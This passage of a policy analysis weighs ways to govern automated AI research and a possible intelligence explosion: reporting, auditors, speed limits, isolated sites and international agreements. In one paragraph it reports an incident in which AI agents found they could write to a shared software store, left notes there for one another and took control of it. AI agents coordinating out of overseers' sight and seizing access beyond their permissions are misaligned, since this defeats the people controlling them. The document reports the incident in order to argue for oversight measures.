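Embedded auditors could check the reports. Chan and colleagues compare these auditors to nuclear inspectors and bank supervisors, whom a company can't dismiss. The September paper also suggests that outsiders test a model before its developer starts using it internally, much earlier than a test before release.

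In their summary for GovAI, Chan and colleagues propose a "speed limit on capabilities growth". The effect of a limit would depend heavily on the period over which growth is measured. Claude Mythos Preview scored about 8 points above the model Anthropic had released two months earlier, a gain that used to take six months. A limit of 4 points a quarter, roughly the old pace, would have forbidden that jump, but a limit of 16 points a year would have allowed it, even though the average speed is the same. As with a ban on recursive self-improvement, an enforceable limit might have to cover what goes into a training run, such as computing power or methods, rather than the model's score afterwards.

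They also suggest that companies run some tests and automated research on isolated computers, such as those on networks with no physical link to the internet. Software barriers alone failed in the OpenAI incident. Clark describes in *Import AI 468* how agents discovered that they could write files to a shared software store, left notes there for one another and eventually took control of it. A physical gap would have been harder to cross, but it would also slow researchers down when they bring in data and software. IFP cites estimates from the research organisation RAND that a small, highly secure data centre would cost $37–50 million and a larger version $277–345 million. A frontier company could easily afford either, but the centres would be designed to run models rather than to train the largest ones.

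| Option | What it needs | When it acts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting of key indicators | Common definitions and, ideally, a legal duty | Before and during an acceleration | Companies produce the figures |
| Embedded auditors or government staff | Technical experts with secure rights of access | While the research is under way | They may become too close to the company |
| Speed limit | A trusted measure of progress and power to enforce the limit | Once a company approaches or exceeds it | Companies learn a model's abilities only after training |
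| Secure, isolated sites | Protected buildings, chips and networks | Before the riskiest tests or research begin | Slower work, and no control over research elsewhere |
| Verified international agreement | Reliable verification and consent from the US and China | After long negotiation | Hidden data centres |

Reporting and auditors could start soonest and would provide information that the other options depend on, but they would not slow anything down. The options that could slow development take longer to prepare, which is a good reason to begin work on them before the reports look alarming.

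Some of the September paper's other proposals are cheap. Governments could run war games that simulate an intelligence explosion, write emergency plans for a loss of control, and tell one another how they would respond if a rival suddenly expanded its automated research. A war game could reveal, for example, that no official had the authority to ask a data centre to pause a particular job.

### The heads of state's call

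Two months after the employees asked for an international effort, leaders outside the US made their own request. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) appeared on 21 September with the names of 22 leaders and ministers, including the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya and Singapore and the president of the European Commission. Neither the United States nor China was on the list, although their companies build nearly all of the most capable models.

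The leaders want companies to accept mandatory testing and independent evaluation before deployment, and governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also want UN members to explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses a capability threshold. The last idea resembles IFP's plan, except that crossing a threshold would trigger a meeting of governments rather than directly shift resources.

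If "deployment" includes internal use, the testing would come early enough to inform decisions about automated research, but if it means only release, the testing could come months too late. The leaders do not define the word, mention automated research, or say who would make the testing mandatory.

AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reports that on 23 September the heads of major AI companies also asked the UN to regulate their technology. In *We must pressure AI companies*, Brakel (2026) welcomed their call on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning think tank. He went further by urging governments to press companies to limit recursive self-improvement immediately, until research had made it safe, and to invest in verification for a future deal between the US and China. This reverses IFP's order, since the limit would come first and companies would have to justify lifting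 it.

### Thin evidence and lost benefits

Sceptics of early action can point out that nobody has shown an intelligence explosion will happen. Google DeepMind reported no significant acceleration, and METR's estimate for Anthropic relies on evidence that few people can see. Toner and colleagues note that some observers compare AI tools in research to modern programming languages or spreadsheets, which made people more productive without starting a runaway loop.

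IFP responds by favouring measures that cost little or remain useful even if the sceptics are right. A better-funded CAISI could also test models for hacking and biological risks, and reports on automation would provide the missing evidence. This is a strong argument for reporting and technical expertise, but not for a speed limit, which would be expensive if the danger never came.

Slower progress could also delay medical treatments, scientific discoveries and economic growth. IFP argues that its version of pacing need not cause these delays, because companies would give customers more access to existing models. That is true where poor access is the obstacle, but some treatments may need stronger models than anyone has now, and the wait would harm people who need them. Doing nothing could also cause delays. IFP fears that if a serious incident catches the government unprepared, the public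 will demand cruder measures, such as bans on new data centres, that would also block beneficial uses of AI.

### Competition with China

A slowdown that binds only American companies could let Chinese ones catch up. IFP puts the US lead at about eight months. If the US slowed to half China's pace, the lead would last 16 months. It might last longer, because Chinese developers learn partly from American models and would have less to copy.

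IFP wants the US to extend its AI lead over China so that it can use some of the extra time for safety without falling behind. The US now has roughly ten times as much AI computing power as China, and IFP thinks stricter export controls could raise that to more than a hundred times. It estimates that these controls, together with action against distillation, could extend the lead to over two years in the best case.

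But the strategy could undermine the agreement it is meant to make possible, because Chinese officials may doubt that a country trying to widen its lead wants a fair deal on pacing. IFP replies that the US and the Soviet Union verified arms agreements while they competed, and recommends using the US-China AI dialogue to develop common guidelines. The comparison is encouraging, but AI progress would be harder to verify than the number of missiles, because a software improvement can double what a data centre achieves without any visible change.

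### Capture by large companies and abuse by governments

The largest companies asked for many of these measures and would have the most influence over their design. They could favour tests that they already pass, or persuade officials to treat smaller and open competitors as reckless. Chan and colleagues would apply the strictest rules only to companies at the frontier or above a threshold of research ability, which would spare most small developers. Brakel also worries that governments might protect companies from lawsuits in return for accepting inspectors, and he insists that oversight must not come with that protection.

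Governments could abuse the same powers. Chan and colleagues warn that a poorly designed system might let a government slow down every company except a favoured one. Officials inside companies could also pass valuable knowledge to the military or help leaders use advanced AI against their opponents. IFP therefore rejects any new regulatory body that someone could easily misuse.

The strongest reply is that the US government already uses broad powers over AI models without clear rules, as it did in the summer. Published thresholds, written reasons and a right to appeal could restrain how it uses them. These safeguards depend on courts and legislators who understand the technology well enough to challenge an official's claims. The September paper therefore recommends using AI tools to strengthen checks between branches of government, and giving citizens and civil society access to systems that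 can help them detect and contest abuse.

### Leaks and the risk of faster racing

Every additional auditor or official who sees a company's research could leak it. Spies might also find it easier to break into one government database than into several companies' networks. Officials can reduce the damage from a leak by collecting only what they need, since a figure for the pace of progress reveals much less than the training method behind it. IFP argues that most leading companies already know the general trends and that the public interest outweighs the remaining commercial concerns. It makes an exception for new breakthroughs that foreign companies don't know about.

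Even a harmless-looking figure could speed up a race, though. If a company reports that automation has doubled its pace, its rivals may invest more in automation. Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, describes a more surprising effect in his newsletter. *Racing to Ruin*, by researchers at MIT and Columbia, mathematically models two companies developing a technology that becomes more likely to cause a disaster as they improve it. Each company can stop, but does not know whether its rival is rational enough to stop too.

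When trust is very low, both companies race until disaster strikes. At intermediate levels of trust, they might both stop immediately or both race until disaster, and more transparency can make disaster more likely. Suppose each company needs a year to find out whether the other has stopped. Waiting for proof means a year of extra danger, so a company with some trust in its rival may prefer to stop at once. If finding out takes only a month, waiting adds much less danger, and the company has a reason to let its rival stop first. Both may then wait for each other indefinitely. If each company can find out almost immediately, stopping first becomes safe again, because a rational rival will follow at once and an irrational one will gain very little.

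The model includes only two companies, and both know exactly how the danger grows, so it cannot predict what Anthropic or OpenAI would do. But it suggests that quarterly reports could be a poor basis for an agreement to stop, even if they are useful for detecting an acceleration. Confidential reports would keep rivals from reacting to each other's figures, but would also keep them from seeing whether anyone had slowed down. A trusted agency could quickly confirm that each company was keeping to a common limit without revealing the companies' figures or methods, but only if it already had inspectors and verification tools.
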